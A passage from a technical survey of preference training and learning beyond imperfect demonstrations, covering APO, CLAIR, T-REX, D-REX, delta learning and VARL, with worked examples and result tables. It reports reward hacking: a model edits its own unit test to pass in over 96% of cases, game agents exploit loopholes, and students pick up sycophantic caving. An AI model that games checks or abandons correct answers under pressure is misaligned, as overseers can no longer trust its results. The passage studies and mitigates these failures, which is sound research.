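The three-answer example shows why lowering a chosen answer can help. The policy gives answers of quality 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 with probabilities 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, for a mean of 0.895. Suppose that, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, APO-zero raises the chosen answer's log-probability by one and lowers the rejected answer's by one, while APO-down lowers them by one and two. The policy's mean quality becomes:

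| Pair | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 chosen over 0.4 (weak winner) | 0.846 | 0.960 |
| 0.7 chosen over 1.0 (reversed label) | 0.763 | 0.757 |

With the weak winner, APO-down frees probability for the best answer, which isn't in the pair. When the label is reversed, both losses lower the best answer's probability relative to the middling one's, and APO-down also raises the worst answer's probability from 5% to 21%. Choosing between these losses can't fix a reversed label, because both assume that the chosen answer is better.

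D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the losses on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The scores below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The starting model scored 41.45%. Each change is an average over 18 checkpoints.

| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, mostly weak winners | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
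| The model's own answers, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over the model's answer | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over the model's answer | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

APO-down did best on the pairs whose winning answers were mostly weak, and APO-zero did best on the revisions, as the paper's argument predicts. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between checkpoints, which was typically one or two points. On the model's own answers, APO-zero had the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the better average.

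The last row is the closest to imputed labels, because the preferred answer was chosen by source alone. GPT-4-turbo was the stronger model, so most labels were presumably right, yet DPO and both APO losses lowered the score. Plain fine-tuning on the same chosen answers raised it by 0.49 points. APO-down's result is unstable, since it changed from −12.51 to +0.16 on a later version of the benchmark, but DPO's remained clearly negative. The harm fits Curci and colleagues' account that training exploits differences between writers that have nothing to do with quality.

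### Revising the model's own answer

The revised answers in that table come from a procedure called CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The model writes an answer, and a stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision the chosen one. This is meant to ensure that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, since the label depends on whether an edit improved a particular answer rather than on whether one source generally writes better than another.

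In one of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' examples, the user asks about a table of restaurants. The model's answer counts two Parisian restaurants in one line and three in the next, and GPT-4-turbo corrects the two to three. Because most of the wording stays the same, training on the pair concentrates on the changes. On average, the original and revised answers shared 43% of their tokens, while the model's answers and those GPT-4-turbo wrote independently shared 24%.

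GPT-4-turbo wrote both the revisions and the independent answers used as the chosen side, so the difference in results supports the idea that small edits matter. With APO-zero, the best checkpoint trained on the revisions gained 7.65 points, while the best one trained on the independent answers lost 1.70. The gain closed 45% of the gap between the model and GPT-4-turbo.

An edit can still carry the reviser's habits. In the restaurant example, GPT-4-turbo also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which the table doesn't support. The trained model's answers grew by about 520 characters after training on revisions with APO-zero, but they grew almost as much after training on its own ranked answers.

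People can revise answers too, as they did during the development of Llama 3.1. This could keep human input useful after the model writes better answers than people do, because someone may be able to spot a mistake in an answer they could not have written. But the reviser can also introduce mistakes, which matters more as the model improves.

Suppose a reviser fixes half of the wrong answers and breaks 5% of the right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, then out of 100 revisions, 10 fix an answer and 4 break one. If the model is right 95% of the time, only 2.5 fix an answer and 4.75 break one, so most of the pairs that differ in correctness have reversed labels. Revisions break more answers than they fix once the model's accuracy passes about 91%. Letting revisers leave good answers alone and checking each edit a second time would help. Deliberately damaging an answer, as Llama 3's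 developers did, avoids this problem because it doesn't require the reviser to be better than the model.

### Choosing which actions to imitate

In games and robotics, a developer can apply the ranking premise to single actions instead of whole answers. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, did this with a margin loss. The agent estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$, and at every state in the demonstrations, training minimises

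$$J_E = \max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where $a_E$ is the expert's action. The margin $\ell$ is zero for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss reaches zero only when the expert's action leads by at least 0.8. If the agent correctly values the expert's action at 5 and another at 6, the loss is 1.8, and it pushes the better action down and the expert's up.

Ibarz and colleagues trained their Atari agents with this loss, which held the agents back in Enduro. Hester and colleagues also kept it on throughout training, but their agents learned from the game's true score too. These agents beat the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 games, including Enduro, Breakout and Pong, while pure imitation did not match the human in any game. The margin loss directly affects only the states the human visited, so an agent can still improve in other states. Even in the visited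 states, the true score partly counteracts the loss.

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, nevertheless warned that the margin loss could make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. They trained a simulated robot arm with a filter, the Q-filter, that turns imitation off wherever the robot seems to have found something better:

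$$L = \sum_i \big\|\pi(s_i) - a_i\big\|^2 \;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big].$$

Here $a_i$ is the demonstrator's action in state $s_i$, and $\pi(s_i)$ is the policy's. The bracket equals one if the demonstrator's action has the higher learned value and zero otherwise, so the policy moves towards that action only in the first case. If the filter wrongly keeps a mediocre action, the policy imitates it, but no separate term marks the policy's own action as bad.

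With demonstrations from a person in virtual reality, the robot learned to stack three blocks with a 99% success rate, compared with 1% for plain copying. It needed no reward until all the blocks were in place. The demonstrations did not have to be good, and in a puck-sliding task only 7 of 100 succeeded. Removing the Q-filter slowed learning in the three-block task. The filter's effect was mixed on taller stacks, where Nair and colleagues ran each method only once or twice.

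The Q-filter has an advantage over a fixed judge because its value estimates come from real rewards and keep updating as the policy tries new actions. But those estimates are poor early in training. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) reports worse results with a Q-filter than with gradually reducing imitation, and suggests that early errors in the value estimates and the abrupt switching of imitation on and off caused this. *SCAPE* (2021) also notes that such switching can make the updates oscillate and keep the policy from settling.

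*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so the robot stops imitating the demonstrator only when the policy's action looks better by at least that margin. With a tolerance of 10% and a policy action valued at 10, the robot keeps imitating unless the demonstrator's action is valued at 9 or less. This makes it less likely that errors in the value estimates will cause the robot to ignore good demonstrations, but the policy keeps copying actions that are slightly worse than its own. A developer could start with a large tolerance and reduce it as the estimates become more reliable.

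## Learning which way is better from imperfect examples

Filtering and relabelling need a judge that can still assess the policy's answers accurately as the policy improves. Without one, a developer can still avoid marking the policy's best answers as bad. A modest change is to treat policy samples as a mixture of good and bad. A more ambitious one is to leave them unlabelled and rank imperfect examples against each other, hoping that whatever separates poor examples from mediocre ones also separates mediocre ones from excellent ones.

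### Treating policy samples as a mixture

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) addresses a problem with GAIL. Once a robot often completes its task, its successful runs look like the expert's, and the discriminator may rely on irrelevant details such as the lighting to tell them apart. Xu and Denil instead train the discriminator to separate success from failure. They treat demonstrations as successes and the policy's runs as unlabelled, and assume that a share $\eta$ of those runs succeed.

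If someone had sorted the policy's runs, the loss would be

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log D] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

Nobody has sorted them, but the average over all policy runs is $\eta$ times the average over successes plus $1-\eta$ times the average over failures. Subtracting the successes leaves the failures, and the demonstrations can stand in for the successes. The corrected loss is

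$$L_{\text{PU}} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D] + \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)]\Big).$$

The true loss on failures can't be negative, but a flexible network can push this estimate below zero by memorising the demonstrations. The maximum removes any benefit from doing so, though Xu and Denil allow a little slack below zero. With the maximum in place, the discriminator also can't lower its loss by confidently rejecting more than a share $1-\eta$ of the policy's samples. Which samples it accepts depends on how similar to the demonstrations the network represents them as being.

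With $p$ and $q$ again for the expert's and the policy's probabilities, the ideal discriminator is

$$D^*(y) = \eta\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

provided that $\eta p$ never exceeds $q$. Suppose the policy's successes look exactly like the demonstrations and make up a share $\eta$ of its samples. Then $q = \eta p$ for every success, and $D^*$ is 1. GAIL's ideal discriminator would output $1/(1+\eta)$ for the same successes, which falls towards 0.5 as the policy improves. The correction therefore stops penalising successes for becoming common.

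But 1 is also the highest possible output, so a run better than any demonstration can't score higher than one that only matches them, and it may score much lower. In the three-answer example, the largest share that fits the formula is 0.25, which gives outputs of 1, 0.60 and 0.07 for the answers of quality 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The best answer still ranks last because the method treats anything much more common in the policy's samples than in the demonstrations as failure. The best answer avoids this penalty only if the discriminator can't tell it from the expert's answers.

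Xu and Denil chose $\eta$ by trial and kept it fixed. On a task where a simulated arm lifts an object, 0.5 worked best. Lower values made the discriminator reject nearly everything, and higher ones made it accept nearly everything. They acknowledge that $\eta$ should rise as the policy improves, but leave that to future work. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also used 0.5 throughout. If 90% of the policy's runs succeed while $\eta$ stays at 0.5, the ideal output for a success drops to 0.56, barely above GAIL's 0.53.

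With 50 demonstrations, the corrected method came close to the expert at lifting and learned faster than GAIL. It also did much better at stacking blocks, though it fell short of the best possible performance. None of these tests began with a policy better than its expert. A newer loss in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also stops at the expert's level, because it vanishes once the policy matches the expert.

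### Fitting a reward to ranked demonstrations

To go further, a method needs some evidence of what would be better than the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, took it from a ranking. Their method, T-REX, starts with runs ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. It fits a reward $\hat r(s)$ for each state $s$, so that higher-ranked runs have higher totals:

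$$L_{\text{T-REX}} = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s) - \sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)\Big).$$

Here $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means run $j$ ranks above run $i$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with each run's total reward as its score. An agent then learns to maximise $\hat r$ by reinforcement learning.

Suppose a walking robot's demonstrations cover 2, 4 and 6 metres and are ranked by distance. GAIL would train the robot to move as it did in the demonstrations. T-REX instead learns a reward that explains the ranking. A reward for each metre does this, and would give a 12-metre run a higher score than any demonstration. But a reward that stops rising at 6 metres explains the ranking just as well, so whether T-REX surpasses the best demonstration depends on how the reward network generalises.

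Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked by true score. They trained the reward network on thousands of pairs of short clips, with the score and remaining lives hidden. The agent trained with this reward network beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. Crowd workers who watched videos of the Atari runs ranked 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues also ranked runs by when the agent produced them, assuming later runs were better, as in DITTO's checkpoint pairs. On most tasks, the results were comparable to those from true rankings.

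### Making the ranking with noise

Often a developer has demonstrations but no ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, made one by damaging a copy of the demonstrator. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels, replacing a set share of its actions with random ones. For Atari, the shares were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
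3. Rank every run above the runs with more noise.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss, and train a new policy on it.

"More noise is worse" is also an imputed label, since nobody compares the runs. It is safer than "the demonstration is better than the policy's sample" because both runs come from the same copied policy, and the lower-ranked one has more noise deliberately added. The new policy's own runs are never ranked, so its improvement can't make the labels wrong. Brown and colleagues also checked the label before relying on it, and found that the copied policy's average score fell almost steadily to that of random play as they added noise.

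The label fails if the copy is no better than random play, because adding noise then does no harm and may even help. Noise also disrupts the demonstrator's bad habits as well as the good ones. If a driver always takes a needless detour, the detour will be most common in the runs with the least noise, and the fitted reward function may reward it.

In many games, the random actions added as noise also end a run early, so the learned reward might amount to a bonus for staying alive. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained agents on a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX beat those agents in every game except Pong.

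| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

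These scores are averages from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. The two methods also learned from different demonstrations, so their scores are hard to compare. On two simulated robots, D-REX beat the best demonstration by 77% and 418%.

### When a policy can beat its demonstrator

The D-REX paper also proves a condition that guarantees a better-than-demonstrator policy. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total of true rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount $\gamma$ below one. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one, the trained policy beats the demonstrations whenever

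$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side measures how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy $\pi^*$. On the right, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference, for any one feature, between its expected discounted total under the trained policy and under the best policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest error of 0.05 per step, the second term is 10. If the best policy's expected return is 90, the demonstrations must average below 80 for the inequality to hold, even when $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero. The method is therefore most likely to help when the demonstrator performs badly.

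The error bound covers every state, including those that only a better policy would reach, so it assumes that the reward extrapolates well, which is in doubt. A ranking does rule out some wrong rewards. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration look optimal, but it is inconsistent with one run ranking above another. The paper proves that about seven random constraints on the reward would remove 99% of the ambiguity. But comparisons between noise levels aren't random constraints, because they all involve the same copied policy.

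### Two weak models and a stronger student

Geng and colleagues' toy experiment with headings showed that the same idea works for language models. Their *delta learning hypothesis* is that a model can learn to give better answers than either one in a preference pair, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some informative way. The "delta" is the gap in quality between the two.

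In an early test, Geng and colleagues removed from the UltraFeedback dataset every answer by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained that model and a larger one on what remained. The scores are averages on eight benchmarks:

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
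| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports results for two 8-billion-parameter students trained on answers from smaller Qwen3 models. Both students got worse when trained to copy the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, but slightly better when trained to prefer those answers over the 1.7-billion-parameter model's.

The Tülu result is more striking, because the pairs from two small Qwen models matched a far more expensive dataset. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge to label their pairs. GPT-4o rated their chosen answers lower on average than Tülu's, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44.

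On one benchmark, MATH, the 3-billion-parameter teacher scored 63.1, while the student improved from 31.2 to 42.6, so the student's gain could have come from learning from a stronger teacher. The student did pass its teacher on AlpacaEval 2, scoring 36.1 against 17.8, but that benchmark uses a language model as judge, and it accounted for more than a third of the total gain. Pairing two small Llama models gives a clearer example. The better of the two scored 75.7 on the school mathematics of GSM8K, just below the student's initial 76.0, and training on the pairs raised the student to 81.5.

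Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to see how large the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers should be. The student's score rose as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities the student gave to both answers fell during that training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall harmed the student because both answers were much better than its own.

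### Why the difference can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The student, the two teachers and the correct rule are each a direction in a $d$-dimensional space. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Training makes the better teacher's label more probable and the worse teacher's label less probable, so on average the student moves along the difference between the teachers' directions.

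Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct rule and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their unit-length directions at right angles to the correct rule, which represent their errors. A small step improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle.$$

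The left side grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's errors. It is usually small for random errors, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. With a student that is 80% accurate and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

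The requirement becomes much stricter as the student's lead over its teachers grows. With the same teachers, the paper's formula gives about 480,000 dimensions for a 95% accurate student and about 300 million for a 99% accurate one. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and language models have billions of parameters, but their errors aren't random, and models trained on similar text probably share many misconceptions.

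The improvement can also be small and temporary. If all the errors are at right angles to each other, the 80% student peaks at 80.2%, then falls to 57% with unlimited training, which is the accuracy of the difference direction itself. The student improves more when the teachers share most of their errors, because shared errors cancel in the difference. With a correlation of 0.9 between the teachers' errors, the peak is 81.6%. That may be one reason to take both teachers from the same model family.

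### Why these labels don't reverse

Delta learning also labels answers by their source, since the larger model's answer always wins. What matters is whose answer loses. For pairs from two fixed teachers, the ideal score of an answer is

$$\log\frac{p_c(y)}{p_r(y)},$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities that the better and the worse teacher give it. The student's own distribution doesn't appear. In SPIN's pairs, the student takes the place of the worse teacher, so the score counts against its own improvements.

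In the three-answer example, when the chosen answers are human and the rejected answers come from the early weak policy, one ideal update at $\lambda = 1$ raises the strong policy's mean quality from 0.895 to 0.931, while SPIN's update with the same chosen answers lowers it to 0.70.

However, a correct label doesn't guarantee a useful direction. Suppose the worse teacher gives the bad, middling and best answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the better teacher gives them with probabilities 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The better teacher's mean quality is higher, at 0.685 against 0.55, but it gives the best answer half as often. Training on these pairs lowers the strong policy's mean quality from 0.895 to 0.796. The better teacher improved by replacing bad answers with middling ones, and the strong policy has little to gain from that change because it rarely gives bad answers.

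### Where the direction breaks

T-REX, D-REX and delta learning all assume that the direction of improvement learned from weak behaviour also holds for behaviour better than the examples. In Hero, T-REX scored zero, although one demonstration had scored 13,235 points. In Pong, it learned a reward that favoured long games in which neither side clearly won. When trained on runs by novice human players, it beat the best human in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

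An agent can also score highly when its learned reward is poor. T-REX's reward for Q\*bert matched the true score poorly on new runs, yet its agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained. D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole in the same game. Both agents beat the demonstrator, but neither result shows that the learned reward measured good play.

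In language models, the direction can include differences unrelated to quality. The OLMo 3 models are a large example, because their developers adopted delta learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OLMo 3 preference data contains 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B's answer chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's, another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 conversations with several turns. *Olmo 3* reports that the first two kinds improve different tasks and work best together. Qwen3-32B is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter student that Blank and colleagues studied, so this is not a case of learning from weaker models.

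Blank and colleagues measured how often that student abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, for instance by asking "Are you sure?". The rate rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after. Training on the delta pairs alone raised it to 35%, and swapping their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Yet the chosen answers agreed with the user's stated view no more often than the rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%), and hardly any of the conversations resembled the test.

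The larger teacher gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the student apparently picked up this difference from texts that didn't show it. Across students trained on 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates, as the log-ratio score would predict. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious training pairs barely helped. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates, or having a judge pick answers from many models, which produced less than half the increase in the student's rate.

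Style can interfere in the same way, which may explain Curci and colleagues' poor results with pairs from two fixed models. Length alone probably doesn't explain them. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, but their OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results, and there the chosen answer was longer less than half the time. A stylistic habit can also reveal the label within one subject even if it doesn't predict the label over the whole dataset, for example if the larger model uses more headings in mathematics and fewer in code.

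Results on mathematical reasoning are more favourable, though they raise doubts about what the student learns. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (*Decomposing the Delta*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions over a 3-billion-parameter model's. It did about as well as when trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, sorted by whether their final answers were correct. Using stronger models for the preferred solutions hardly changed mathematics scores but raised scores in science and programming.

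They also built pairs from a single model's solutions, varying which ones had correct final answers. The student started at about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its score to 73.0%, but training it to prefer the incorrect ones also raised its score. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. That doesn't fully explain the result, since incorrect solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from preference training itself, regardless of which solution is labeled better. Swapping the labels did lower scores in Geng and colleagues' experiment, so a developer who sees an improvement should also train with swapped labels before attributing the improvement to which solutions were preferred.

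A more direct test is to score examples known to be better than anything in the ranking. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX this way on runs far better than the demonstrations. The learned reward tracked the true score well in five Atari games, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in all five. For a language model, a developer with a verifier could collect correct answers to problems that both teachers get wrong, then check whether the learned score ranks them above the teachers' answers. The verifier would only need to cover this test set, not every training pair.

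## Using human data only for what it still does better

If a verifier can check every training answer, the developer doesn't need demonstrations to show which answers are correct, but demonstrations can still teach a model things the verifier doesn't measure, such as how much of a program to change when fixing a bug, or how much a thousand stories should differ from one another. Damani and colleagues built VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which uses a verifier to check whether an answer is right and a discriminator trained on demonstrations to assess whether it resembles human work.

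### A pass mark multiplied by a discriminator's score

Let $V(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. A function $\phi$ extracts chosen features from the answer, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that those features came from a demonstration. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = V(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

This is a *gated reward* because the discriminator's score counts only if the answer passes the verifier. A failing answer gets no reward, however human it looks. The discriminator therefore trains only on demonstrations and policy answers that passed. If it also trained on failing answers, it could tell the two groups apart largely by spotting mistakes, which the verifier already does.

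Suppose the verifier in the three-answer example passes only the best answer. Humans give that answer 20% of the time, and it makes up all of the policy's passing answers, so the ideal discriminator scores it 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. The other two answers get zero, so training still favours the best one despite its low score.

The log-ratio reward would not work here because it would give the best answer a reward of $\log 0.2$, or −1.61, and the policy could get a higher reward by failing. Damani and colleagues use the discriminator's probability instead because it stays between zero and one.

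### Fixing bugs without rewriting the program

The bug-fixing data comes from programming competitions. Each example has a problem statement, a faulty program, unit tests and a human's fix. The discriminator reads the problem and both versions of the program, but not the policy's reasoning.

VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, and its edits closely matched the human fixes in size. Reinforcement learning with the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model often rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) also found that rewarding only correctness made repairs more accurate but increased unnecessary edits, both in Python and in the hardware language Verilog.

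In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, a faulty program stores the result of Python's `sort()`, which returns nothing, and uses the wrong symbol for powers. The model fine-tuned on human fixes corrected the power symbol but left the sorting mistake. The model trained on unit tests alone replaced the whole program with a different formula, which was also wrong. VARL corrected both mistakes and kept the rest of the program.

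The discriminator's reward did not improve accuracy on its own, so the improvement came from the unit tests. But a discriminator can teach correctness in other settings. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter student to write answers that a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, mistakes for its own. The student never saw a correct answer or a verifier's result, yet its accuracy rose by 5 to 13 percentage points on commonsense questions, mathematics, programming and database queries.

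This worked because the stronger model's guesses about authorship depended heavily on whether an answer was right. When a correct answer was changed slightly to make it wrong, the correct version earned the higher reward in at least 91.5% of comparisons in every subject. The teacher was also 26 to 41 points more accurate than the student, so resemblance to the teacher's work was a good proxy for correctness. It would presumably become a worse proxy as the student caught up.

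Even with a strong teacher, the signal can fail to penalize answers in the wrong format. With GPT-5 Mini as the judge, the student's mathematics score fell from 55.7% to 33.1% because the student drifted into a format the test didn't accept. A gate that used the same test would have given those answers no reward.

### Writing stories that vary as human stories do

No program can check whether a story is good, so Damani and colleagues used a language model as the verifier. A story passed if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose it over a highly rated human story written for the same prompt on a Reddit writing forum.

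The judge had therefore ranked every model story in the discriminator's training data above the human's. If the discriminator's labels marked human stories as "better" and model stories as "worse", the judge's rankings would contradict all of them. In VARL the labels only mean "human" and "model", and the judge assesses quality.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, compared the final stories with human ones. The model won 2% of these comparisons before training and 22% after VARL. Reinforcement learning with the judge's reward alone did slightly better, but with 200 test prompts the margin of error on the 22% is about six points, so the difference may be noise.

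The two methods differed much more in variety. More than half of the stories from judge-only training had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix on 15 features such as genre, pacing and type of ending.

The discriminator received Gemini's description of each story rather than the story itself. Each description had five short sections, covering plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between long and short during training, and the policy earned less reward from the judge.

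### Resisting a flawed verifier

In the third experiment, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. Training ran the model's copy of the test, so the model could cheat and earn full marks by editing the test to accept anything. A protected copy of the test measured true accuracy.

The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. Training with VARL raised the model's true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as the accuracy from training on the protected test, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Without the discriminator, it cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model.

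A rough calculation shows why the penalty was too weak. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats in 5% of its answers. A policy that always cheats, but otherwise writes as that model does, has a KL divergence from it of $\log 20$, about 3.0. At the strongest setting tried, $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty subtracts only 0.03 points of reward, while raising the pass rate from 20% to 100% adds 0.8 points.

VARL's policy started to cheat around the 30th training step but soon stopped. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work. The formula partly supports this. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, an ideal discriminator scores a cheating answer 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and an honest one about 0.64. But once the share of cheating answers falls to 10%, the same as in the demonstrations, both kinds score 0.5 and the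 discriminator no longer discourages cheating.

The observed 1% is therefore lower than the theory predicts. Perhaps the policy had come to cheat so rarely that training had few cheating answers to reward. It would be risky to count on the same result with demonstrations that contain more cheating.

### Multiplying the two scores or adding them

Splitting a reward into what to do and how to do it predates VARL. In *AMP* (2021), animated characters learn from a task reward plus the score of a discriminator trained on clips of natural movement. Damani and colleagues also tried adding the scores, which made little difference in bug fixing but worked much worse on the task that allowed cheating.

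Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and get a discriminator score of 0.6, while cheating always passes but scores only 0.05. The average rewards are:

| | Honest attempt | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Scores multiplied | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Scores added | 0.80 | 1.05 |

When the scores are added, an answer that is certain to pass gains more from passing than it loses from being caught by the discriminator. Multiplying the scores prevents this and requires no weights. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also recommends multiplying quality by diversity, because one score can dominate the sum when the two are on different scales. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead gives no credit for diversity until an answer reaches a quality threshold set for its prompt.

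Damani and colleagues describe resemblance to human work as secondary to correctness under their reward. This holds for any single answer, since a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one, but a correct answer that looks very unlike human work earns hardly more. Across many answers, the policy can therefore trade correctness against resemblance. Passing 50% of the time with a mean discriminator score of 0.50 earns an average reward of 0.25, the same as passing 62.5% of the time with a mean score of 0.40.

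Multiplying can lower accuracy somewhat in practice. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and measured the size of its edits directly instead of using a discriminator. Their precision score is roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed.

| Reward | Programs passing | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests alone | 55.1% | 13.8 |
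| Tests multiplied by precision | 52.6% | 3.3 |
| Weighted sum of tests and precision | 52.3% | 2.6 |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 |

PreciseCoder also adds its scores, but it combines precision with the share of bugs fixed and puts the two parts of the reward on a common scale first. This kept the edits small without lowering the pass rate.

### Live musical accompaniment

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, November 2025) is a second test of combining a task reward with a discriminator. The model learns to add chords to a melody as someone plays it, without knowing which note comes next. The task reward comes from learned models that score how well the chords fit the melody. A policy trained on this reward tends to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything.

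The researchers trained a discriminator to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in collections of pop and folk songs. They added GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, with equal weight to the task reward and to penalties for breaking basic rules, such as by falling silent.

The table below shows results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of time the melody's note belongs to the current chord, and variety is roughly the number of distinct patterns across all the accompaniments.

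| Chords from | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.368 | 29.5 |
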